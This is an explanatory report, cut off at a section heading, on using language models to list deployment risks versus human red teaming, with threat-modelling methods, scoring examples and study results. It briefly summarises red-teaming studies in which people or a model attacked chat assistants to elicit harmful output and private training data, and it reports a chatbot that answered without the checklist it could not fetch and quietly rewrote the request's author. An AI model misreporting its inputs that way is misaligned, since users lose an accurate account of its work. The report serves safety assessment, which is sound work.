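# Using language models to list the risks of a deployed system, compared with human red teaming

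## What is the difference between listing a system's risks and testing for them?

An organisation that releases a system that runs on a language model usually wants to know how people could misuse it and how it could go wrong without anyone intending harm. To find out, someone can either read a description of the system and list what might happen, or use the system and try to make it fail. People did both before language models existed, and language models can now do both too. Given a page about a new product, a general-purpose model will write a plausible list of concerns within minutes. Having people attack the product takes much longer and costs much more, so it matters how much of their work the list can replace.

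Listing and testing both concern the risks of a deployment, which is a system in use in a particular setting, with its users, data, tools and safeguards. One model can have many deployments, each with different risks. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues point out in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) that false information is a serious risk when a user asks about politics but a minor one when the user is writing fiction. Some risks are misuse risks, meaning that someone may deliberately use the system to cause harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. In its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST lists identifying misuse risks and measuring them as separate objectives.

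### Where the two practices come from

Listing a system's risks comes from software security, where it is called threat modelling. It means working out from a system's design who could attack it, how, and with what effect. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement by fifteen practitioners and academics, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system". The analyst works from a diagram or a description, so the system need not exist yet. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg's *The threats to our products* gave Microsoft's product teams a checklist to use in the design phase. The checklist, STRIDE, is named after the six kinds of threat it covers: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). By 2008, according to Shostack's *Experiences Threat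 Modeling At Microsoft*, the company's method was to draw a data flow diagram, which shows where data enters, moves and is stored, and to go through STRIDE for each element of it. Microsoft wanted non-experts to be able to do this.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military used the term by the 1960s, when a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security borrowed the term, which could there mean modelling an adversary and mapping weak points, while hands-on attacking was called penetration testing. In AI, the meaning has shifted towards hands-on testing. NIST defines AI red-teaming as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, and in this report human red teaming means people attacking or probing a running system to make it fail. But Feffer and colleagues found no consensus on what the term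 covers, so a report of "red teaming" may not mean that anyone tested the running system.

Red teaming of generative models grew quickly in 2022. OpenAI began bringing in outside experts that year with its image generator DALL-E 2 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*), and Anthropic published a large red teaming study. From 2023, researchers also used language models to anticipate harms. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) mentions the first tools that apply language models to the threat-modeling method STRIDE. In *RiskLens* (2026), a model writes failure scenarios for a product based on past incidents with similar features.

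### Who does the work, and what the work is

Whether a model or a person does the work is a separate question from whether the work is listing risks or testing for them, and all four combinations exist.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year master's students in computer science list threats using STRIDE. The researchers measured how many valid threats the students produced per hour and how correct the results were. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of task to a model. Their tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, listed threats from diagrams and descriptions of deliberately flawed practice applications, without interacting with the applications.

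The standard example of testing by people is an Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers to talk with AI assistants and get them to say harmful things. In automated red teaming, software, often a language model, generates and runs the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues describe work by Perez and colleagues from the same year in which a language model replaced the human attackers. It got a chat assistant to make offensive remarks about groups of people and reveal private training data.

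| | Listing possible risks | Testing the running system |
|---|---|---|
| **A model does the work** | Adamov and colleagues: a GPT-5 tool writes threats from diagrams and descriptions | Perez and colleagues: a language model attacks a chat assistant |
| **People do the work** | Scandariato and colleagues: 57 students apply STRIDE to a design | Ganguli and colleagues: 324 crowdworkers try to elicit harmful replies |

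Suppose a bank asks a model to list the risks of its new customer-support assistant and gets 40 items. It then hires a red team, which documents ten failures, only four of which are on the list. The two exercises differ both in who did the work and in whether they tested the assistant, so comparing them can't show that models are worse than people at anticipating failure. Experienced people who saw only the diagram might also have listed four of the ten, and a model with access to the running assistant might have found all of them. The bank would need at least one of these further comparisons before it could attribute the six missed failures to the model.

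In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) compared language-model tools with people on the same task, listing threats. They evaluated 56 threat models, written by six tools for two applications with biometric authentication, against four baselines representing the work of human novices and experts. The tools did poorly, especially on expert-level threats. This is evidence of how well the models of the time listed threats compared with people, but it doesn't show what either would have found by attacking the applications. To isolate the effect of testing, a study would need to have the same people list threats from the design first and then attack the system.

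### Hypotheses and findings

A typical item on a risk list, such as "A user could obtain another customer's records", is a hypothesis about the system. It may be a very good one. AzureGoat, one of the practice applications that Adamov and colleagues used, has a flaw of roughly this kind, called an insecure direct object reference. The software gives a record to anyone who supplies its identifier, without checking that the person is allowed to see it. But the same item could be written about an application that does make this check.

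A finding is a failure that someone has shown on the running system and recorded so that others can fix it. For the bank's assistant, it might be a transcript in which a tester logs in as one customer, types a request and receives another customer's balance. OWASP's *Reporting*, a chapter in a widely used guide to testing web applications, says a report should give enough information for an engineer to understand, replicate and resolve the vulnerability, along with its likelihood and impact. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's red teamers usually record the prompt, the output, a category, a risk level and the reasons for that level.

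Listing a risk in detail is not the same as testing for it. A threat profile, as NIST defines it, names the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how that use would cause harm. Someone could carefully fill in all four for the bank's assistant and still be wrong if the assistant has a safeguard that the description left out.

A list item establishes only that a failure is conceivable, while a finding shows that it can happen on the version tested. OWASP's sample disclaimer calls a test a "point in time" assessment, and after an update the finding is a hypothesis again until someone reruns the test. A finding from one system is also only a hypothesis about another. Derczynski and colleagues propose risk cards that each pair a named risk with a sample prompt and a harmful output, ideally from a real exchange, but they advise against identifying the model because models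 change so fast. For anyone else's deployment, such a card is a well-motivated guess about what to try.

Neither a list of risks nor a red-team test can prove that a system is free of a particular failure. If a list leaves a failure out, that is very weak evidence that the system doesn't have it. A failed attempt to trigger the failure is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on who made the attempt and how long they spent. NIST advises developers to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a realistic attacker.

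How often a failure will occur is harder to establish, whether by listing or by testing. NIST asks developers to estimate a likelihood for each threat profile, and a language model will readily supply a number, but a system description doesn't show how many customers will try to read someone else's records. Counts of red-team findings mostly don't measure ordinary use either, though they look more like measurements. The crowdworkers of Ganguli and colleagues made 38,961 attacks, and about 80% of these came from some 50 people. One model received 17,739 of the attacks because the researchers wanted training data from it. At each turn the workers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad one. Feffer and colleagues add that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to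 get there. Counts like these largely reflect where testers spent their effort. Estimating the rate at which customers will meet a failure requires sampling what customers do.

Whether testing or listing is more useful for judging severity depends on the kind of failure. If the assistant gives a tester another customer's balance, the transcript already shows the harm, and the main thing left to establish is how many accounts the same trick exposes. If the assistant gives advice that could help a criminal, the transcript shows only one step towards harm. As NIST points out, harming the public often requires a series of tasks, of which a model helps with only some, and physical equipment or distribution may be the harder part. In such cases, a list item that carefully sets out every step can help more in judging severity than a test finding alone, though it is still an argument rather than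 an observation.

### Scoring a list against known risks

To measure how good a model's list is, researchers need to compare it with a reference list, which is the set of known risks, vulnerabilities or incidents for the system. Recall is the share of the reference list that the model's list covers. Precision is the share of the model's list that is correct and applies to the system.

In the bank example, the reference list might have 20 risks and the model's list 40 items. Of those items, 15 match the reference list, but some repeat each other, so they cover only 12 different risks. Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. A reviewer then checks the other 25 items and decides that 11 describe real risks missing from the reference list, while 14 are wrong or do not apply. Precision is 26 (15 plus 11) out of 40, or 65%. If a researcher had instead counted every unmatched item as an error, precision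 would have been 15 out of 40, or 38%.

Recall also changes with the reference list, even when the model's list stays the same. If the bank adds the 11 new risks to its reference list, assuming they are all different, recall rises to 23 out of 31, or 74%. If it instead adds ten failures that a red team found and that were on neither list, recall falls to 12 out of 30, or 40%.

A tool's measured recall depends a good deal on where the reference list comes from. Adamov and colleagues used vulnerabilities that were deliberately present in their test applications, including 63 in a practice banking application. Working from the data flow diagram alone, their tool covered 46 of the 63, a recall of 73%. These vulnerabilities certainly exist, whereas an expert's list may include some that don't and miss some that do, and experts disagree with each other. The study did not count false positives because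 the number of valid threats to a system has no upper limit. This is a fair reason not to treat an unmatched threat as an error, but it also means that listing more threats can raise a tool's score and cannot lower it.

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, which used 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, ran into the same difficulty. The models produced some plausible threats that were missing from the reference data, and a strict count of precision would have marked them as mistakes. Morozumi and Hayashi, in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025), used an even stricter standard, counting a model's scenario as a hit only if it matched an incident in the archives of a past project. A real risk that had not yet led to an incident, or that nobody had recorded, would count as a miss.

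### Broad wording

Both scores also depend on how broad the items are. "Privacy breach" matches almost anything that can go wrong with a bank's records. If a list for the bank's assistant had just five items (privacy breach, fraud, misinformation, unfair treatment and security failure), a lenient judge might match all 20 reference risks to them. All five items also apply to the system, so recall and precision would then both be 100%, but an engineer couldn't use the list to repair anything.

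The rule for matching therefore matters as much as the reference list. In the study by Adamov and colleagues, an expert marked a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described either the vulnerability or the condition that makes it exploitable. The second option is lenient, since a single item about missing access checks could cover several separate flaws. Mollaeefar and colleagues automated the matching with sentence transformers, models that turn sentences into numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. This makes the scoring repeatable, but somebody still has to decide how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match. One hit that Morozumi and Hayashi accepted is more specific. It describes a bug that spoils the matching of participants in one of five rounds, so that some people get few matches or none.

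In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti ask that a threat description pinpoint the design flaw and be specific to the system. A scorer can build this into the matching rule by accepting an item only if it names the data at risk and how someone would reach it. Under that rule, the recall of the five-item list for the bank would fall from 100% to zero.

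## How is a language model asked to list the risks of a deployment?

The usual procedure is to describe the system, choose a structure for the prompt, generate a list of risks, merge duplicates, check each risk against the description, and record what the exercise left out. Published tools automate different parts of this procedure, but a person can do every step manually with an ordinary chatbot.

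For example, an online pharmacy might plan to release a chat assistant that answers questions, looks up orders and starts refills.

### Describing the system

A useful description covers the system's purpose, users, data, tools and safeguards. For the invented pharmacy, it might read:

> The assistant answers questions about medicines and orders. Anyone can ask a general question, but customers must log in to look up an order or start a refill. The assistant can read product leaflets and order histories. It can start a refill only for an existing prescription, and a pharmacist approves each refill before dispatch. It refers questions about a customer's own dose to a pharmacist.

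Many system owners have a diagram rather than a text like this. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at the bank JPMorgan Chase that turns an architecture diagram into a description in four passes. A model first writes a long account of the components, entry points, data flows and security boundaries. It then writes a shorter version, a list of the features that matter most for the analysis, and a list of the components to include. Each pass builds on the text from the earlier ones, so an early mistake carries through to the threats. Users can view and edit the text along the way, and correcting one wrong sentence about a database at this stage is much quicker than removing every threat the model derives from it.

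The description should also include what happens after the system produces an output. In pilot experiments for *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) described a system that detects toxic language in employees' emails. When they didn't specify what the employer would do with a detection, both crowd workers and GPT-3 wrote about ways to misuse the system instead of its harmful consequences. They then added that the system would notify the employee's manager.

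A model can write a lot about pharmacies in general, but it has no way of knowing certain facts about this one unless someone supplies them:

- **Actual permissions.** The assistant may be meant only to read orders, while the account it runs under can also change them. Such details can alter a risk a great deal. In *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, one risk received a higher severity score in a particular scenario because the attacker there needed no special privileges.
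- **Past incidents.** If customers received each other's parcels last year, that is probably the most useful thing anyone could add to the prompt.
- **Local law.** A model may have absorbed the pharmacy rules of many countries, but it needs to know where this pharmacy sells and which rules its lawyers think apply.
- **How people really work.** A pharmacist who approves hundreds of refills an hour is a weaker safeguard than the description suggests.

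Giving the model more access helps with some of this. Crossman and colleagues mention STRIDE GPT, an open-source tool that accepts code repositories as well as descriptions. Code can show whether the order lookup checks who is asking, but it seldom contains customers' complaints or staff habits.

### Open requests and checklists

The simplest prompt is an open request, which gives the model a description of the system and asks what could go wrong. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gave GPT-4 a paragraph on a technology's functions, domain, stakeholders and users, and asked for a single negative impact in one sentence. They left all known concerns out of the paragraph, which makes sense when testing whether models can anticipate harms, but the owner of a real system has no such reason to leave anything out.

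An open request leaves the model to choose what counts as a risk, how much detail to give and when to stop. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) gave a deliberately simple request to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its reply gave them a choice between covering the whole system or a single component, and between two catalogues of AI threats. A newer model might well make these choices itself, and the user might not notice. The choices can also change with the wording of the request. *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, warns that changes too small to matter to a person can dramatically alter a model's output, and recommends a set of tuned and tested prompts.

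A checklist gives the model categories to work through. With STRIDE, the pharmacy would ask the model about spoofing, tampering and the other four kinds of threat for each of the assistant's tools. Under repudiation, the model might write that a customer could deny having asked for a refill, a risk that an open request could easily miss. But STRIDE is a list of security threats, so a model that sticks to its six categories will tend to leave out accidents, such as a customer misreading a correct answer and taking the wrong dose.

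The choice of checklist affects the resulting list of risks. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compares three threat modelling techniques on one system with generative AI components. The techniques differed substantially in how abstract the threats were, how finely they divided them and what they focused on, but all three identified the same two processes as targets for denial of service.

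The text of the checklist has to be in the prompt. In *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, another post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the prompt contains a one-sentence feature request from "a user" and a link to a security checklist, but not the checklist itself. The chatbot reported that it couldn't retrieve the checklist and answered anyway. It also rewrote the request so that it came from "a privileged user", which changes who the feature is for. A person reading the whole reply would notice the failed link, but software that keeps only the rewritten request would lose the warning.

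Including worked examples in the prompt may also help. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested small models on assigning STRIDE categories to six threats against 5G networks. Adding examples raised average scores by roughly 9 to 17 percentage points in three of four model groups, but made almost no difference in the group with the smallest models. This is only indirect evidence about how well models list risks, because classifying existing threats is easier than producing them.

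### A grid of stakeholders and failures

A checklist of threats gives little information about who gets hurt. *AHA!*, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", addresses this with a grid that has stakeholders as rows and kinds of AI failure as columns. For each cell, the tool writes a vignette, a short fictional scene that stops just before the harm. For a hiring system, the vignette might put the reader in the place of a qualified applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected. The reader then completes a sentence that begins "you may be harmed because".

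Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five systems, for hiring, loans, content moderation, monitoring of workplace messages and disease diagnosis. GPT-3 suggested the stakeholders for four of them, working from a list that the researchers had written for hiring, and the researchers refined its suggestions. The columns came from four either-or choices, which gave 16 combinations:

- whether the error was a false positive or a false negative
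- whether it happened once or repeatedly
- whether it was egregious or of unspecified severity
- whether or not the vignette named a type of harm, such as financial strain

Three crowd workers completed each vignette, and GPT-3 completed it three times.

People and GPT-3 worked from the same vignettes, so their answers can be compared fairly directly. The researchers judged 288 of the 4,113 answers (7%) not to be meaningful, and people had written 63% of those. The two sources produced similar numbers of distinct types of harm. In the hiring scenario, people averaged 11.1 types per stakeholder and GPT-3 averaged 10.9. But GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost resources or opportunities, and well-being, while people wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning portrayals of groups.

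Combining the two sources raised the average in the hiring scenario to 13.6 types per stakeholder, with gains in the other four scenarios too. The combined set also drew on about twice as many answers, so some of the gain may have come from volume rather than from mixing people with a model. The 98 people were crowd workers, and over half of those who answered a question about their familiarity with similar AI systems had little or none. The comparison therefore doesn't show how GPT-3 would have done against specialists, and GPT-3 is now a very old model.

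The type of error in each column affected which harms the answers described. In content moderation, false negatives (toxic posts that the system missed) led to more answers about demeaning portrayals, while false positives led to more about lost resources and opportunities. Whether an error happened once or repeatedly made no significant difference, perhaps because the two vignettes were worded so similarly. The rows, which listed people the system could affect, also helped. One of the nine responsible-AI professionals whom the researchers interviewed said they would not otherwise have thought of content moderators as people the system could harm.

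AHA! covers harms from the system's own failures and intentionally leaves out malicious use. The pharmacy could add a column for it. Later work, including *ECHO* (2025), pairs stakeholders with biased behaviours in the same way.

Buçinca and colleagues didn't publish their prompts, so Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) built an open version and published its prompts in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*. The first prompt asks for the stakeholders, the second for a vignette, and the third for a summary that specifies the harm. The model sometimes mixed up the rows, and in one answer the recipient of toxic emails suffered because the system had failed to detect the recipient's own toxic language. Zhang and colleagues also added a prompt that gives the model only the text of the harm and asks for its likelihood, from low to very high.

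### Retrieval and repeated runs

A tool can look up relevant passages and put them into the prompt instead of relying on what the model learned in training. Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) do this for privacy threats in *PriMod4AI*. They start from LINDDUN, a privacy checklist with seven categories, and a collection of attacks on AI models that they compiled from about 30 sources. Software splits both into short passages and uses a sentence transformer to make them searchable by meaning.

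The tool then takes the system's data flows one at a time and records each flow's source, destination, data type and sensitivity. It finds the seven catalogue passages closest in meaning to the flow and adds them to a fixed prompt. The model returns each threat with a justification and a label for the catalogue it came from. For stored face data in one test system, the model warned that someone could reconstruct facial traits from the numbers that represent a face. This threat came from the second catalogue, since LINDDUN doesn't cover such attacks.

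Retrieval lets a reviewer trace an item to a source, which is an advantage over an open request. But a source doesn't show that the threat applies to the system, and the catalogues may be incomplete or out of date. A tool can also retrieve the owner's own design documents and earlier threat models, as Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose. They expect problems with terms that only one company uses, and with retrieving so much text that important details get lost. For the pharmacy, ten pages on how refills work would probably be more useful than the whole company wiki.

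Any of these prompts will give a somewhat different list each time it is run. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) measured this variation in a related task, using a model to find bugs in software. Ten identical runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which only 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in just one. On average, three runs recovered 76% of the total and five recovered 86%. Nearly all of the variation came from the model calling the same piece of code a bug in one run and a false alarm in another. A model that writes risks from a description has more freedom, so its lists could well overlap less.

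Researchers can merge the lists from repeated runs, which adds errors along with real risks, or they can treat each run as a vote and keep the items that appear most often. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) found that runs agreed more often on valid security requirements than on invented ones, so appearing in more runs is some evidence that an item is valid. But voting doesn't always help. In the 5G study, the best setup scored 69% with a single run that always took the model's most probable output, and 65% when the researchers kept the categories that appeared in at least half of ten varied runs.

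It seems best to use votes across runs to decide which risks to review first, and not to delete a risk just because only one run produced it, since unusual risks are the most likely to appear only once.

### Simulated stakeholders

In the grid, the stakeholders are the people the system affects. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) have the model write from each stakeholder's point of view and let these simulated stakeholders suggest other stakeholders. They tested the method on a companion chatbot, but it also applies to the pharmacy.

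The software starts with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. It gives the model the use case and one role, and asks which other stakeholders are significantly affected by the system or have influence over it. For the pharmacy, the model might respond to the end user role by naming a daughter who orders for her father, and to the daughter role by naming his home-care nurse. The software merges roles with very similar descriptions and repeats the process until no new roles appear or it reaches a set number of rounds.

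The software then turns the suggestions into a network by linking each role to the roles it named. It removes weak links and breaks loops so that information flows in one direction. In the version the paper favours, called a small-world network, related roles form tight clusters and a few links connect the clusters. Each simulated stakeholder writes risks after seeing the ones its immediate predecessors in the network wrote in the previous round. The nurse would see the daughter's concern about missed deliveries and might add that a missed delivery of insulin is an emergency. Between rounds, another instance of the model removes duplicates and tidies the wording, and is instructed to keep minority views.

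The last step ranks the risks by who raised them. One option uses betweenness centrality, which measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two other roles. A risk's score is the sum over all the roles that raised it:

score(risk) = Σ betweenness(role)

Suppose the daughter has a betweenness of 0.30 because she connects the family to the pharmacy, while the developer, designer and regulator have 0.05 each. A risk that only the daughter raised scores 0.30 and one that the other three all raised scores 0.15, so the daughter's risk ranks higher even though fewer roles raised it. Ranking by degree centrality, which is based on how many direct links a role has, would tend to favour widely shared concerns.

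Neither ranking measures how likely or severe a risk is. The scores depend on a network that the model proposed, so if the model leaves out the home-care nurse, the scores won't reveal the omission. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated stakeholders can become caricatures of marginalised groups. They present the method as preparation for workshops with real people, and say that organisations must not give its output to auditors or regulators in place of real stakeholders' testimony.

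### Turning the output into a usable list

The pharmacy doesn't need any of this machinery to make a start. It could put its description into a chatbot with a prompt such as this one, which is also invented:

> List the ways someone could misuse this assistant and the ways it could cause harm without anyone intending it. Go through each tool and each kind of data in turn. Consider customers, their caregivers, pharmacists and delivery staff. For each item, quote the part of the description it depends on. If an item depends on a fact missing from the description, write that fact as a question.

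Six items from the reply might be, in shortened form:

1. Refills could be misused.
2. A customer takes a general answer about a medicine as personal advice and takes the wrong dose.
3. The assistant starts a refill of a medicine that the customer's doctor has since stopped.
4. A customer describes a medical emergency, and the assistant treats the message as a question about an order.
5. The assistant supplies a prescription medicine to someone without a prescription.
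6. A pharmacist approves a refill for a treatment that has ended.

The next step is to merge duplicates. Software can find items with similar wording, but wording is a poor guide to whether they describe the same problem. A better test is whether one repair would fix both. The pharmacy can merge the third and sixth items, which involve different people, because both would be fixed if the order system recorded that the doctor has stopped the medicine. Two items about a stranger seeing an order should stay separate if one involves a shared phone and the other a faulty lookup.

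A reviewer then compares each remaining item with the description. The fifth item contradicts the description, because the assistant can start a refill only for an existing prescription. That is a reason to remove it from the main list, but the pharmacy should still test the safeguard, since the description may be wrong. Someone has to ask about the refill of a stopped medicine, because the description mentions a pharmacist's approval but not whether the pharmacist can see the doctor's latest decision.

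Models can do part of this checking. Crossman and colleagues describe a privacy tool, PILLAR, in which a model assesses whether each possible threat applies to the system and gives an explanation. The tool that Adamov and colleagues tested also uses a model to remove invented items automatically. But if the description of the system is wrong, a model that checks items against it will accept items based on those errors, so people who know the system should review the result. Crossman and colleagues had bank experts do this, each for a system the expert had already analysed by hand, and the experts rejected 85 of 246 threats as false positives.

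Reviewing a model's list of harms is tedious, and the people Buçinca and colleagues interviewed worried that a tool like AHA! replaces thinking up harms with sifting through them. According to the Shostack blog, models also write long, confident text, so reviewers get bored while reading something that is easy to believe. A list of 20 items that someone reads carefully is probably more useful than a list of 200 that nobody finishes.

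"Refills could be misused" survives the check because it is too vague to contradict anything. To make it testable, the pharmacy needs to name the actor, the route, the asset and the harm:

| | For the pharmacy's assistant |
|---|---|
| **Actor** | Someone who shares a home with a customer |
| **Route** | Starts a refill in a chat that the customer left logged in |
| **Asset** | The customer's prescription medicine |
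| **Harm** | The customer runs short, and the other person takes a drug that nobody prescribed for them |

A tester can now leave a test account logged in for an hour and then ask for a refill. If the assistant starts one without asking for a new login, the tester has shown that the risk exists. The original wording could also cover a customer who orders refills too early to stockpile them. That risk involves a different actor and needs a different fix, so it should be a separate item.

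Finally, the pharmacy should record what the exercise left out: parts of the system missing from the description, stakeholders nobody considered, rejected items with the reasons, and open questions. It should also keep the prompt, the model version and the number of runs, so that someone can repeat the exercise after an update. Such records can easily become a formality. When Shostack joined Microsoft, its threat modelling process had 17 steps and began with a list of assumptions that nobody ever used. He cut the process to five steps. Each open question should therefore go to someone who can answer it. The pharmacy's engineers can find out what the refill tool's account can change, and its head pharmacist will know whether the staff who approve refills can see that a doctor has stopped a medicine.

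## How many of the known risks does a model's list contain?

In published tests, recall (the share of a reference list that a model's list covers) ranges from 44% to 100%. The highest figures come from tests on practice applications that developers deliberately built with ordinary security flaws. The lowest comes from a comparison with risks that practitioners thought up in workshops. A system's owner can't use the middle of this range to estimate how much a model's list leaves out, because the tests counted different things as known risks and used different rules to match items to them.

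### Flaws planted in practice applications

Adamov and colleagues got the most favourable results. They ran their GPT-5 tool, ThreMoLIA, on two practice applications and compared it with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which uses no language model. Microsoft's tool takes a diagram of the system and applies a fixed library of threats to each element according to its type, so the same diagram always produces the same list. In Verreydt and colleagues' example, which uses the six STRIDE threat types, a user on the diagram gets two threats (someone could pose as the user, and the user could deny an action), while a process gets all six.

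The researchers kept the known flaws out of the input and used them only for scoring. On AzureGoat, an application built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the GPT-5 tool covered all seven known flaws and Microsoft's tool covered four. Microsoft's tool missed the insecure direct object reference described earlier. It also missed cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a site to run code in another user's browser, and server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets the server to send requests for them.

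Seven flaws are too few to say much about a tool's general recall. If a tool had a 65% chance of catching each flaw, independently of the others, it would still catch all seven about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The second application, a practice bank called VulnBank, has 63 known flaws and is more informative:

| Tool and input | Flaws covered | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool, diagram | 35 of 63 | 56% |
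| GPT-5 tool, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| GPT-5 tool, some project documentation | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| GPT-5 tool, more project documentation | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| GPT-5 tool, the two documented results merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |

The fairest comparison between the tools is 46 against 35, because the 58 depends on documentation that Microsoft's tool didn't get. The researchers also ran the GPT-5 tool three times for each kind of input, so the merged result combines six runs, while they ran Microsoft's tool once.

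Ten of the 63 flaws concern the bank's AI customer-support assistant. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, presumably because its library has no entries for them, but it found every session-management and client-side flaw. The best runs of the GPT-5 tool found all ten AI flaws and all nine flaws in login and access control. The five flaws missing from the merged result were therefore among the other 44, which are in areas such as money transfers, file uploads, virtual cards and bill payments. Without the AI flaws, the merged result covers 48 of the other 53 flaws (91%) and Microsoft's tool covers 35 (66%), so the AI flaws explain only part of the GPT-5 tool's lead.

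Extra documentation helped, but adding still more did not. The model found 54 flaws with less extra documentation and 52 with more, and the merged result had 58. If the merged result contains everything that either input produced, 48 flaws appeared in both results (54 + 52 − 58), six only with less documentation, and four only with more. Chance differences between runs could explain this, or the longer text may have drawn the model's attention away from something. In either case, an owner who adds documents and runs the prompt again should keep the old list too.

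The study did not count false positives. Adamov and colleagues also did not report how many threats the tool listed, so the 58 covered flaws might have come from a list of 80 threats or 800. They built the tool they were testing, and an expert judged each match, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the scoring.

### What the planted flaws are like

VulnBank's public description, *Vulnerable Bank Application* (Commando-X, 2025), lists 53 flaws in eight groups. The ten AI flaws bring the total to 63, so these flaws probably make up most of the reference list that Adamov and colleagues used.

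Many of the 53 entries nearly repeat others. SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands into a form, appears three times: once for the login, once for the search for companies to pay, and once in general. Failure to check whether a user may see a given record appears four times, under two names. Three entries cover race conditions, where two requests at the same moment might let someone spend the same money twice. "No session expiration" appears in two groups.

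The study's lenient matching rule let one threat cover several flaws, so a list of only three general items, on SQL injection, missing access checks and race conditions, could have covered ten of the 63 flaws, or 16%. A stricter judge might have required each threat to name the place where the flaw occurs. If the merged list covered those ten flaws with three such general items, and the stricter judge credited only one flaw per item, the total for the same list would fall from 58 to 51, and recall from 92% to 81%.

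A data flow diagram also doesn't show most of these flaws. It might show that customers can upload a profile picture, but not that the software accepts files of any type and size. A model that lists such a flaw from the diagram alone has no evidence that this bank has it. It lists the flaw because web applications often have it, which is a good reason to include it among possible risks. But VulnBank's developer chose common flaws, so a model can do well on the test by listing what usually goes wrong. A flaw that depends on one company's own rules, such as who may start a refill at the pharmacy, would be a much harder test.

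Documentation can reveal a flaw more directly. VulnBank's feature list, which is separate from its list of flaws, includes password resets with a three-digit PIN. A model that reads this only has to recognize that a PIN with a thousand possible values is easy to guess. If the extra documentation in the experiment included details like this one, they would explain part of the rise from 46 flaws to 54. Real project documents reveal weaknesses in the same way, so the gain is realistic, but its size depends on how much the documents reveal.

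### Could the model have seen the answers?

Practice applications are public, so a model's training data may include their code, lists of their flaws and other people's solutions. Adamov and colleagues tried to make both applications harder to recognise by renaming them in the material they gave the model, but a model might still recognise a familiar design.

GPT-5 is unlikely to have learned VulnBank's list of flaws in training. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5*, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024, and the developer created VulnBank's public repository in February 2025. GPT-5 could still have learned the flaws in AzureGoat, where the tool got a perfect score.

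GPT-5 had almost certainly learned from applications similar to VulnBank. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), which evaluates how well language models do threat modelling for cloud systems, warns that many existing security tests may not distinguish memorisation from real understanding. This distinction may not matter much to the owner of an ordinary web application, since the flaws a model has memorised are the ones that such an application is likely to have. It matters more for an unusual system, where a high score on VulnBank is weak evidence that the model would do well.

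### Threats that security experts know about

Models do worse against reference lists that people wrote. In the benchmark by Mollaeefar and colleagues, the tools' threats somewhat resembled those of human threat modellers, but the tools still did poorly, especially on expert-level threats.

An overall recall figure can hide this problem. In the earlier example, the bank's list covered 12 of 20 known risks, or 60%. Suppose a novice would have thought of 12 of the 20, and only an expert would have thought of the other eight. If the list covered 11 of the novice's risks and one of the expert's, the bank would have learned little that a novice couldn't have told it. For an organisation that already has a competent security team, recall on the eight risks that need an expert is more useful than overall recall.

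An example from Verreydt and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the benchmark, may help explain the weakness. For a login system based on face recognition, ChatGPT warned that attackers might repeatedly try different feature vectors (the numbers that represent a face) and recommended limiting the number of attempts. This is the standard warning about guessing passwords, with "feature vectors" in place of "passwords". Verreydt and colleagues call it mindless repetition of common security knowledge, and that knowledge is most of what a tool needs on VulnBank.

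*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet on STRIDE, using either one agent or two working together. Its dataset contains 745 known threats for 24 systems. The researchers concluded that the models made threat modelling faster and could help testers identify key risks earlier, but that the output lacked the depth and reliability of threat models written by experts. This conclusion fits the benchmark's result better than it fits the scores on the practice applications.

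### Risks that practitioners named in workshops

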